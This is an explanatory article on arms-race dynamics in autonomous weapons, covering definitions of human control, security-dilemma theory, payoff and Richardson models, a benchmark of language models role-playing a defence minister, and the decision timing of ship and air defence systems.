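# Arms-race dynamics in autonomous weapons

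## What autonomous weapons are and what a security dilemma is

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots". People who fear an arms race in these weapons argue that a military that requires a person to approve every attack needs more time and staff than a rival that has dropped the requirement, and may lose to it. Each side therefore hands more of the decision to machines because it expects the other to do so first, and both may end up with weapons that neither wanted.

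### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", according to the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version said "human operator", but the change matters little because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person. In September 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed on a similar description in Geneva. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that the parties described one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In a joint statement with two other campaign groups, Human Rights Watch (2026) described weapons that select targets by processing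 sensor data instead of taking human input. The Pentagon and the campaigners largely agree on the core of the definition, though they disagree about what to do about these weapons.

A weapon can meet the definition of autonomous with only a sensor and a stored description of the target, without artificial intelligence. As a result, according to an Anews explainer from November 2026, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

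A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because its operator looks at the target through a camera and decides to fire, even if she is on another continent and leaves the flying to an autopilot. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or plans and leaves the decision to people. It may rank a hundred buildings overnight, but a person must order any strike. The American directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so targeting software at a headquarters can fall outside it. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, sees this as a regulatory gap.

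The hard cases lie in between. A loitering munition is an armed drone that waits over an area and destroys itself on its target. The same drone can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the operator's instructions. If she marks one tank on her screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch (terminal guidance), the Pentagon counts the weapon as only semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. If she tells it to hit any tank of a certain model it finds, it is autonomous. Under the American glossary, a target selected by an operator can be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank. According to the UN transcript of the closing session, the chair of the Geneva talks drew the same line, saying that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people name only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack.

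### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about human control usually concern where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) sorted weapons this way, and officials and scholars still use these categories.

In an older Axios article, *Avoiding the AI weapons race*, the Dutch peace organisation PAX described gun turrets on South Korea's border that choose targets themselves but need human approval before they fire. These turrets have a human in the loop, because a person starts each attack and the gun does not fire if the soldier does nothing. If the army changed one setting so that the turret fired ten seconds after detecting an intruder unless the soldier pressed a stop button, the soldier would be on the loop, able to stop an attack that the machine had started. Without the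 soldier or the stop button, the human would be out of the loop, though the turret's hardware would be the same in all three cases.

A turret that fires unless someone objects is an autonomous weapon, of the kind that the Department of Defense calls "operator-supervised". A weapon falls outside the definition if it has a human-authorisation requirement, a rule that a person must approve each attack before it happens.

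DiNapoli thinks the military should drop the loop vocabulary, and part of his case is hard to answer. Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which process the loop is drawn around. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same ambiguity applies to the drones that the US Air Force wants to fly beside its fighters, with the pilot "calling plays". DiNapoli cites a former NATO secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, who regards a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. Similarly, an officer who switches on the border turret at dusk is involved in its operation but has not approved the shot it fires at midnight. Drawing the loop around a single attack removes most of this confusion. It doesn't address DiNapoli's other complaint, that the phrase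 sets no standard for the quality of the involvement, because a soldier who taps "yes" every few seconds without looking still counts as in the loop.

### The security dilemma

The idea that frightened states can harm one another without wanting to is much older than autonomous weapons. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, explained how this happens. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them worry about attack, so they acquire power to be safe. Their power makes the others less safe, and the others respond by preparing for the worst. This cycle can occur even if none of the groups is greedy.

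Most later work uses the version of the security dilemma in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which holds that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. A nervous householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone, but states have fewer such options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but Germany saw that any navy able to do that could also raid coasts and cut off colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain saw it as a threat. Jervis thought the British were right about the German fleet but failed to see how their own navy affected Germany.

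He then asked why the dilemma is more severe at some times than at others, and named two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. This depends on whether offsetting a dollar of the rival's attacking force costs more or less than a dollar, and on whether it is better, with the forces now in hand, to strike first or to wait. Relative cost governs arms races. If each side can restore its safety by answering every increase with one half as large, an increase of 100 leads to replies of 50, then 25, and so on, and the total approaches 200. If each reply has to be a fifth larger than the last increase, the sequence runs 100, 120, 144 and grows without limit. Timing governs crises. If striking first brings an advantage, each side has a reason to do it, and a crisis can turn into war. This condition is usually called crisis instability.

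Jervis's other variable is whether a rival can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If so, peaceful states can recognise each other, an aggressor gives warning when it starts buying offensive weapons, and a treaty can ban those weapons. The two variables combine into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: arms races are likely and striking first pays | A milder dilemma: both sides can be fairly safe |
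| **Rivals can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed; offensive purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage matter as much as the truth. Before 1914, Europe's governments thought that attack had a large advantage and planned accordingly, but trenches and machine guns favoured the defence. Such judgements are hard to make even after a war. Analysts first read the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 as proof that cheap missiles had restored the defence's advantage, but Jervis, writing five years later, could not reach a firm conclusion. People who are sure today which side autonomous drones favour are probably overconfident.

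The security dilemma explains why states that would settle for what they have still arm against each other. It does not explain why a country under invasion arms, because that country is defending itself against an actual attack rather than misreading its neighbour's intentions.

### What a rival can see from outside

Diplomats between the world wars spent much time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless because a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that some weapons were clearly offensive and some clearly defensive, even if others were hard to classify. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon, and the best marker he offered was mobility. A fort cannot cross a border, and a short-range aircraft cannot fly far beyond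 one. Observers can count forts and aircraft, which take years to build.

Software offers no such marker. The American directive provides for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, so a satellite photograph of a drone cannot show which mode its owner will use, and switching modes does not require a factory. A state could require a person's approval in every peacetime exercise and drop that requirement in the first hour of a war, leaving almost none of the warning time on which Jervis's argument relies. Even after an attack, public information often does not show how far people were involved, as Anews noted. This makes verification (checking that a party to an agreement is keeping it) much harder than counting ships.

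However, the code hides only whether a person approves an attack, not whether the weapon is built for one. A turret fixed to a border post doesn't threaten a rival's capital with or without human approval, while a long-range drone looks threatening either way. Removing approval does affect the offensive threat when it changes what a force can do, for instance by letting a handful of operators send a thousand drones over a border at once. A rival who can see the drones but not the software has to guess whether they can be used this way, and prudent planners assume the greater threat.

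Reassurance is difficult even when observers can tell what a weapon does. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can safely reveal peaceful motives only when attack and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. He disagrees with Jervis about how reassuring a defensive advantage is. When defence is more cost-effective, all states buy defensive weapons whatever their motives, so a neighbour cannot infer their intentions from the purchase.

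### Arms race, modernisation and proliferation

An arms race occurs when two or more rivals build up weapons unusually fast in response to one another. A build-up must meet both conditions to count, though journalists tend to check only the speed. An air force that replaces worn-out drones with ones that have better software is modernising rather than taking part in an arms race, because it would do so even if it had no enemy.

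Jervis has a neat illustration of the difference. Missiles on land can destroy the other side's missiles on land, so each side's stock depends on the other's. Missiles in submarines mostly cannot hunt other submarines. Two states that rely on them can each decide how many are enough to deter an attack, whatever the other builds, and the link that makes a race "is severed". Large purchases by both sides would then be no evidence of a race at all. (Jervis added that states might go on matching each other anyway, for fear of looking weak.)

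Proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states or armed groups. It requires either sellers and buyers or designs that are easy to copy, but it can happen without rivalry between the makers. PAX's Daan Kayser told Axios that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, are hard to lock away and would spread widely once someone developed them. An arms race can speed up proliferation by filling the market with cheap designs, but a militia that buys a dozen of these weapons has not joined the race. Scholars dispute whether "race" is the right word for what the great powers are doing with military AI.

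### Four pressures

"Competition drives autonomy" bundles together at least four claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

The plainest case is **too little time to approve**. If a missile will arrive before a person can look, think and press a button, requiring human authorisation means accepting the hit. Under the American directive, certain supervised weapons are already exempt from special senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target only objects, not people. DiNapoli records that General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the command that defends North America, made the general case to the Senate in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act at "the speed of relevance".

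Lost radio links are a separate problem. A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link, and an enemy can drown out the signal, which is called jamming. If approval cannot reach the weapon, the owner must either abandon the attack or let the machine finish it. Under the American definition, a drone that homes in on a tank its operator chose before losing contact is still semi-autonomous. Jamming is enough to explain why a military would want this kind of terminal guidance, but not why it would want a drone that chooses its own targets.

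Another problem is having **too many machines per person**. Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor needs thirty seconds to check a target, and so can check 120 an hour. A hundred drones that each find a target every ten minutes will produce 600 an hour. The army can employ five supervisors or drop the check, and at this scale the choice looks more like one about wages than about survival. With ten thousand drones, the army would need 500 supervisors, and the choice could start to look like one about survival.

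The last is **fear of falling behind**. A state may automate in peacetime because it expects a rival to, whether or not the rival has. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It considered what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and it recommended building. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, told Axios that security bureaucracies have strong institutional incentives to stay ahead, and he warned that treating AI as an arms race can be self-fulfilling. But those incentives may include a bigger budget as well as fear of a rival, and Jervis listed pressure from a military-industrial complex as a reason for arming that makes restraint harder even between peaceful states.

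### Telling competition from cost and convenience

Armies also automate because machines are cheaper than soldiers, because soldiers dislike overnight guard duty at border posts, or because contractors promote their products. Armies with these motives buy the same drones as armies responding to a rival, so the drones alone reveal little about why they were bought. Official explanations are weak evidence too, since a foreign threat is the best argument a defence ministry can give parliament, whatever its actual motive.

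Comparing cases gives better evidence. If jamming drove a choice, autonomy should appear first where jamming is worst, and remote control should survive where the signal is good. If cost drove it, autonomy should appear just as readily in guard duty and in quiet sectors where no enemy is interfering. Timing also helps, because a programme looks more like a response to a rival if it speeds up after the rival's test and slows when the rival slows than if it follows its own ten-year budget. Internal papers from before the decision are stronger evidence than speeches from after it, particularly if they show that officials considered what the rival would do and that this changed their decision.

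The clearest sign of an arms race is a state that pays extra for autonomy, or accepts a weapon its own testers distrust, to keep up with its rivals, since neither savings nor convenience can explain that choice.

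## Models of two rivals deciding whether to automate

Game theorists usually use a small table of payoffs to set out the argument that rivals push each other into automating. The table also shows when the argument fails, but people who cite it tend to leave this out.

### The payoff game

Suppose two rival states each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep requiring human authorisation for their weapons (restrain) or to drop the requirement (automate). The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the state on the left, and the second is its rival's.

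| | Rival restrains | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State automates** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state gets 4 if it alone automates, because its weapons react faster than its rival's. If both hold back, neither has an edge and people still check every attack, so each gets 3. If both automate, neither has an edge, but both have paid for new weapons and given up those checks, so each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival automates faces a faster enemy and gets 0.

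If its rival holds back, a state gets a payoff of 4 by automating and 3 by holding back. If its rival automates, it gets 2 by automating and 0 by holding back. Automating is better either way, so both states automate and get 2 each when they could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A state certain that its rival would hold back would still automate to get the 4, so the model fits rather badly with the usual explanation that states automate out of fear.

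Fear matters more once the model includes accidents. An autonomous weapon may hit its owner's troops, or start a fight that no one ordered. If the expected loss from such accidents is *c*, automating alone is worth 4 − *c*, and joint automation is worth 2 − *c* to each side. When *c* is below 1, each state still prefers to automate whatever its rival does. Once *c* exceeds 1, a state that expects its rival to show restraint prefers to do the same, because joint restraint is worth 3, which is now more than 4 − *c*. But a state that expects its rival to automate still prefers to automate until *c* reaches 2. Between these two values, the model is an assurance game, in which each side prefers joint restraint but restrains itself only if it trusts the other to do so.

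If a state thinks its rival will restrain with probability *p*, restraining is worth 3*p* on average, and automating is worth *p*(4 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(2 − *c*), which simplifies to 2 + 2*p* − *c*. Restraining is at least as good when *p* is 2 − *c* or more. When *c* is 1.5, the state restrains if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 90% when *c* is 1.1 and falls to 10% when *c* is 1.9. When *c* is above 2, restraint is better whatever the rival does, and the competition disappears.

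Much of the disagreement about whether rivals must automate is therefore about the size of *c*, which nobody knows for a weapon still in development. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) pointed out that engineers and programme managers lack accident rates for new technology, and that institutional pressure can distort an organisation's view of its own risks. An army that underestimates *c* may think it is in a prisoner's dilemma when it is in an assurance game.

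A state's choice also depends on its guess about its rival's accident cost. Scharre cites the US National Security Commission on AI, which expected Russia and China to field systems with less rigorous testing than American ones. An American planner who takes this to mean that they hardly care about accidents will expect them to automate whatever the United States does. She should then automate too, even if she puts her own side's accident cost at 1.5 and would prefer joint restraint. Scharre advises states to make their concern for safety visible, for instance by spending money on testing, because a rival finds spending more convincing than speeches.

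The game also leaves out accidents that hurt the other side. If a malfunctioning drone starts a border clash, both states suffer losses, and a state that counts only its own will automate too readily.

### What verification changes

In the assurance game, verification helps by giving each side reason to trust the other. If *c* is 1.5 and a state puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 0.3, it automates. If inspections raise that estimate to 0.7, the state shows restraint without either side having to threaten the other.

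The prisoner's dilemma is harder, because a state that knows its rival is holding back still gets 4 by automating and only 3 by holding back too. Verification works only if it catches cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If *c* is zero again, suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a secret automator before it gains any advantage, and that the other state automates as well once they do. The cheat gets 2 if caught and 4 if not, an average of 4 − 2*q*, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint whenever *q* is above 0.5.

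Even good inspectors don't remove the need for trust. If they catch three cheats in four, a state that cheats an honest rival gets 2.5 on average, which is less than it would get by being honest. But an honest state facing a cheat gets 1.5 on average, while it would get 2 by cheating too. Inspection therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each state does best by matching the other. With these payoffs, a state has reason to be honest only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be honest.

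This kind of inspection scheme is hard to apply to autonomous weapons, because a rival could cheat by changing its software, which may leave inspectors almost no time to catch it before it gains the advantage. Inspectors would also need to see code that armies keep secret, which makes it hard for rivals to agree on verification.

### Language models playing the defence minister

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar dilemma to AI systems. The prompt asks a language model to act as the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose laboratories already fly prototype strike drones that can kill without human confirmation. The minister must either accept verifiable limits on these weapons or accelerate, while the main rival makes the same choice. The prompt describes the four outcomes in words, and they rank in the same order as 4, 3, 2 and 0. Grok 4.1 Fast chose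 to accelerate, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

This is one of 1,535 scenarios, which cover six types of game and many subjects besides weapons. The researchers ran them on 15 models, and in the main results each model played against itself. In the prisoner's dilemmas, the models reached the outcome that was best for both players together 47% of the time on average. Grok did so 2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98%. The average was 57% in the scenarios built on the stag hunt, also called the assurance game. Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as theory predicts. Its rate rose from 18% in the prisoner's dilemma to 85% in the stag hunt, where cooperation can serve a player's own interest. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 59% to 31%.

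None of this is evidence about how states behave. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios to fit payoffs chosen in advance, so the dilemma over autonomous weapons was an assumption of the test, not a finding. GPT-5.1 also matched each risk that involved strategic interaction to about three different games on average. The same rivalry might therefore appear as a prisoner's dilemma in one scenario and a stag hunt in another, and a student of arms races would mainly want to know which of the two it really is.

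The models' answers also depend heavily on how the game is presented. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models picked the self-interested option about 91% of the time. A real defence minister has a parliament, an intelligence service and a history with the rival, and wouldn't become more aggressive just because a description of the situation was removed. The results do matter to a ministry considering asking a chatbot for strategic advice, since the advice could depend on which chatbot it uses.

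### Cutting safety to finish first

The payoff game treats the harm from accidents as fixed, but an army can reduce it by testing the weapon for longer or increase it by hurrying. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They suggested that the model could also apply to other technology races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

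Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

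When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*), up to the maximum safety level of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster. With five teams and the same enmity and μ, 80% of races do. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster.

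Information about capability raises the risk in this model. With the same two teams, the risk is 50% if neither team's capability is known, 67% if each team knows only its own, and 67% if each knows both. With μ at 2, which makes skill matter more, the three figures are 0%, 33% and 42%. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a strong rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues modeled information about how capable rivals are, whereas a treaty inspector reports whether a party is keeping its promise, so their result is not a direct argument against verification. An inspector who also saw a party's best prototypes might reveal both kinds of information.

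The incentive to trade testing for speed also applies to weapons, as does the finding that hostility strengthens it. The model's assumption that the contest ends when one team wins mostly doesn't apply, because an army whose rival fields an autonomous drone first can field its own a year later. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), thought that commercial development could spread military AI quickly and so limit the advantage of being first. He also allowed that military uses might be hard to derive from commercial products, which would favour leading powers such as the United States and China. The model also understates the risk of accidents with weapons, because it assumes that only the winner can have one, when every army that fields a badly tested weapon runs its own risk.

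Militaries sometimes cut tests, though not always because of a rival. Scharre describes how, under schedule pressure, the programme for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline.

Commanders also have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) found it plausible, in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, that wars involving smaller powers and armed groups push fighters into deploying unsafe AI. But this depends heavily on how much speed and performance a safer system gives up, and on how strongly armies prefer reliable systems.

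### Richardson's equations

Build-ups take years, and each side can see some of what the other has bought and respond. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, who also studied the causes of war, described this process with two equations:

dx/dt = *k*y − *a*x + *g*

dy/dt = *k*x − *a*y + *g*

Here *x* and *y* are the two rivals' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides of the equations are the rates at which those levels change. The number *k* is how strongly each rival reacts to the other's arms, *a* is how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back, and *g* stands for grievances or ambitions that would lead it to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. These values can differ between the rivals, but equal ones keep the arithmetic simple.

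The build-up stops when both rates are zero, which for equal rivals happens at a level of *g*/(*a* − *k*). If *a* and *g* are both 1, each side settles at 2 when *k* is 0.5 and at 10 when *k* is 0.9. When *k* is 1.1, each side's reaction outweighs the burden, and arms grow without limit. The arithmetic is the same as for Jervis's replies, which shrink or grow at each round, except that here the cost of arms slows the build-up.

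If *k* were zero, each side would still settle at 1, so that much of its arsenal does not depend on the rival. Rivalry accounts for half of the arms when *k* is 0.5 and nine-tenths when it is 0.9. A build-up driven mostly by rivalry can therefore still level off.

It is hard to tell early on which kind of build-up is under way. If two rivals start from zero and time is measured in years, each reaches a level of about 2.6 after three years when *k* is 0.9, and about 3.5 when *k* is 1.1. After ten years the levels are roughly 6.3 and 17.2. An analyst with three years of rough estimates could easily mistake one kind of build-up for the other.

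In Richardson's model, states react mechanically and never negotiate or change their minds. His equations also track only the amount of arms, so *x* stays the same if an army keeps its thousand drones but removes the human approval step.

### A simulated race for autonomy

*Modelling a race for autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023) is a master's thesis for Delft University of Technology, carried out at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works for the defence ministry among others. It uses system dynamics, a method for simulating stocks that rise and fall over time, with delays and feedback between them. The core of its model comes from a computer version of Richardson's equations that an earlier modeller had built for the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union.

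Two fictitious nations compete for 30 years. Nation A is richer and starts with 1,000 to 5,000 autonomous systems. Nation B has a smaller but faster-growing economy, starts with 100 to 1,500 systems, and generally assigns fewer operators per system because it has what Wilmes calls lower ethical standards. Separate parts of the model track the number of systems each nation has, the systems' level of autonomy and technical quality, and each nation's budget and staff.

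The main feedback loop is a security dilemma. Each nation estimates the other's stock of autonomous systems, with an error of up to 25% either way, and decides how far ahead it wants to be. It then orders more systems, which arrive after a delay and alarm the other side. Better technology also strengthens the loop, because a nation that sees its rival's systems improve wants a larger lead. Budget limits slow the buildup a little, since autonomous systems take funds from other weapons. Adding personnel can speed it up, because each nation also sees growth in the other's staff as a threat.

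Wilmes ran the model 5,000 times with different starting values, and counted a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending, as a share of its economy, rose by more than 50% within five years. About 40% of the runs were arms races, and in roughly four-fifths of those both nations raced. Races were more common when both nations reacted quickly to each other, when B started weak, and when B's AI improved fast. Counting both the number and the effectiveness of its systems, Nation A finished ahead in half of the runs without a race but in only 24% of the races.

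She then capped autonomy at the level where a machine carries out its own suggestion only after a person approves it, which amounts to a human-authorisation requirement on both sides. According to her table, races fell from 40% of runs to 24% when the cap applied from the start, and to 30% or 32% when it came later. But in the text she explains why the early cap led to slightly more races than no cap, and in her summary she says that caps do not reduce races significantly. The thesis does not resolve this contradiction. Her reason for doubting caps still deserves consideration. She argues that nations that can't compete on quality may compete on numbers, and that less autonomous systems need more operators, whose recruitment alarms the rival.

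In other experiments, A could cut off B's funding, components and skilled staff. Cutting off all three reduced races to 10% of runs, and when both nations did this, there were no races. But Wilmes assumed that such efforts always succeed, which rules out a spending race when both nations block each other's spending.

Wilmes acknowledges the model's limits. The 40% is not a probability, because she gave every value in her ranges equal weight and had to estimate many of the ranges. In two-thirds of the races, at least one nation spent more than 46% of its economy on defence, which she regards as extreme. The model leaves out diplomacy and actual war, and in it a defensive system alarms a rival as much as an offensive one. All the experts she interviewed worked in Dutch defence.

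A less obvious limit is that the model gives a nation no reason to keep a person involved, since every step up in autonomy makes a system more effective by the same amount and operators cost money. Wilmes's finding that B can beat an A that insists on "too much" human control therefore follows largely from how she set up the contest. If the model had included a sizeable penalty for accidents, A's operators might have been worth the expense.

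### Whether there is an arms race at all

In 2015, a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Scharre replied six years later that no such race was happening. He relied on the political scientist Michael Wallace, who measured the speed of a build-up by the growth of military spending. Wallace took growth of 4% to 5% a year, after inflation, as the historical norm. He put growth during arms races above 10%, and sometimes as high as 20% or 25%. Wilmes uses a similar threshold of about 8% a year on top of economic growth.

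American spending on military AI was far below this level. Bloomberg Government estimated it at $5 billion in research and development for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more on AI, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. A country that leads in AI may gain more from higher productivity across its economy than from any weapon.

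Scharre has since kept to this view. In an interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that having a technology first, or having the best version, matters less than working out how to use it, as armies once had to do with tanks and aeroplanes. His interviewer, Rodriguez, summed up his account of the United States and China as an "adoption competition", with AI at roughly 1% of the American defence budget. On this account, a military with excellent software could still fall behind if its officers don't trust the software or its organisation doesn't suit it.

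Scharre is right that the spending figures do not show an arms race, but they could hardly have shown one. Doubling the Pentagon's $5 billion in AI research spending in a single year would have increased its total budget by only 0.7%, far below Wallace's threshold. Battleships were expensive enough for a naval race to show up in national budgets, and software may never be. The $5 billion figure is also old and covers all AI research, so it is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. The comparison with electricity is similarly broad. It is a good reason to avoid the phrase "AI arms race", but a drone that picks its own targets is a weapon, whatever its technology is called.

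The more important reply, which Scharre makes himself, is that a security dilemma can arise without abnormal spending. He quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who wondered in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors went "to Terminators" that made faster decisions, even bad ones. Each side might automate more just to keep pace, and neither would gain. Scharre compares this to what biologists call an arms race, in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither gets ahead. He thinks armies could have an "arms race in speed" without meeting the usual definition of an arms race.

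Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argued that making a rival less secure can be useful, for instance by deterring an attack, and that competing is sometimes rational even when the rival will arm in return. Competing is harmful when the rival's response leaves both sides worse off. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of French work on gas, and soldiers on both sides suffered more while neither side gained a significant military advantage.

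## Ship and air defence against fast missiles

The "arms race in speed" that Scharre describes has a precedent at sea. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find and shoot at a missile without anyone approving the shot. The US Army has had Patriot, a ground-based system with a similar setting, since 1984. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists both, along with the Aegis system, among weapons that have long been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. All three meet the definition of an autonomous weapon when their automatic settings are on.

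### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fire

Air defence systems mostly work in the same way. A radar picks up an object and measures its path and speed, a computer works out whether the object is a threat and which threat to deal with first, and a gun or launcher fires. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found that this basic method had hardly changed since American engineers built the Mark 56 during the Second World War.

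Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* fact file, it searches for, evaluates, tracks and fires on targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them. The computer classes an object as a threat if it is getting closer, its path leads to the ship, and its speed falls within a range that the crew can adjust. Guns of this type seldom have the electronic identification that larger systems use to recognise friendly aircraft, so they distinguish a friendly jet from a missile mostly by its path and speed. SIPRI assumes that crews normally run such guns with a human on the loop, though there is little public information about the rules crews follow.

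Aegis, which the Navy introduced in the 1980s, is a ship-wide combat system for both attack and defence. Crews use its fully automatic mode only to defend the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles.

The Army fielded Patriot in January 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and later adapted it to ballistic missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. He explains that Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are more likely, and the Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode.

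Patriot crews began using the system's automatic mode in the Gulf War of 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles, because people could not direct such a fast and complicated engagement step by step. Outside scientists disputed how well Patriot had performed, but the Army was pleased with it, and afterwards gave its operators less training and put less experienced crews in charge.

### How much time a crew has

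If a warship's radar is 25 metres above the water and a missile approaches at a height of 5 metres, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 30 kilometres away. (A standard rule of thumb multiplies 4.12 by the sum of the square roots of the two heights in metres, which gives 29.8 kilometres.) The time left depends on the missile's speed. The two speeds here are illustrative, one slightly below the speed of sound and the other well above it.

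| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| **From first detection, at 30 km** | 100 seconds | 33 seconds |
| **Over the last 2 km** | 7 seconds | 2 seconds |

SIPRI reports that Rapier, then Britain's main air defence system, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile. If an officer also needs thirty seconds to check the target, the ship fires after 36 seconds. The slower missile is then still 19 kilometres away, and the ship may have time for a second shot, but the faster one would have hit the ship three seconds earlier. An officer who answers within ten seconds can still fire at the faster missile when it is about 16 kilometres away, but can do little more than accept or reject the computer's recommendation.

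Several missiles arriving at once use up an officer's time even when they are slow. An officer who needs 30 seconds per target can check three in 100 seconds. A fourth missile arriving with them hits before the officer has finished checking it.

An operator cannot approve each shot over a missile's last 2 kilometres. Phalanx fires 75 rounds a second, so it can fire about 500 at a missile that takes seven seconds to cover that distance. An operator who took three seconds to approve would lose 225 of those rounds, and the faster missile would strike before the operator decided. Some tanks carry systems that intercept anti-tank missiles, which must react even faster. A system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if the missile was fired from at least 400 metres away. All 17 models of these systems that SIPRI found complete the whole interception without human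 approval.

A navy can sometimes get more warning time instead of automating. The 30-kilometre limit comes from the horizon, so a radar on an aircraft at 5,000 metres could in principle detect the same missile about 300 kilometres away, which gives nearly 17 minutes' warning at the slower speed. But the navy has to keep an aircraft in the air and pass its data reliably to the ship, and if either fails, the crew again has only 100 seconds.

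### What people decide instead

When nobody can approve each shot, people make their decisions earlier. They set the zone in which the system may fire, using the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft to determine where an attack is safe. They also choose the system's mode and when to switch it on. Work (2021) pointed out in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the person activates such a weapon before it has selected a target.

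A captain who switches on the automatic mode is therefore judging whether an attack is likely and whether anything else is flying nearby. Even a careful judgement can be an hour out of date when the gun fires. The captain can still stop the gun, although in the last few seconds this power is mostly theoretical. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, pointed out that at such speeds, even when a rule requires approval, the operator may have only a brief chance to object.

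Official language can hide this shift. *Meaning-less Human Control* quotes a 2014 parliamentary answer by Lord Astor of Hever, who said that Britain required a human to authorise weapons release even for Phalanx. He may have meant that a human authorised each burst of fire, in which case British crews were giving up much of the gun's speed. Or he may have meant only that a human switched on the automatic mode, after which the gun could choose its own targets.

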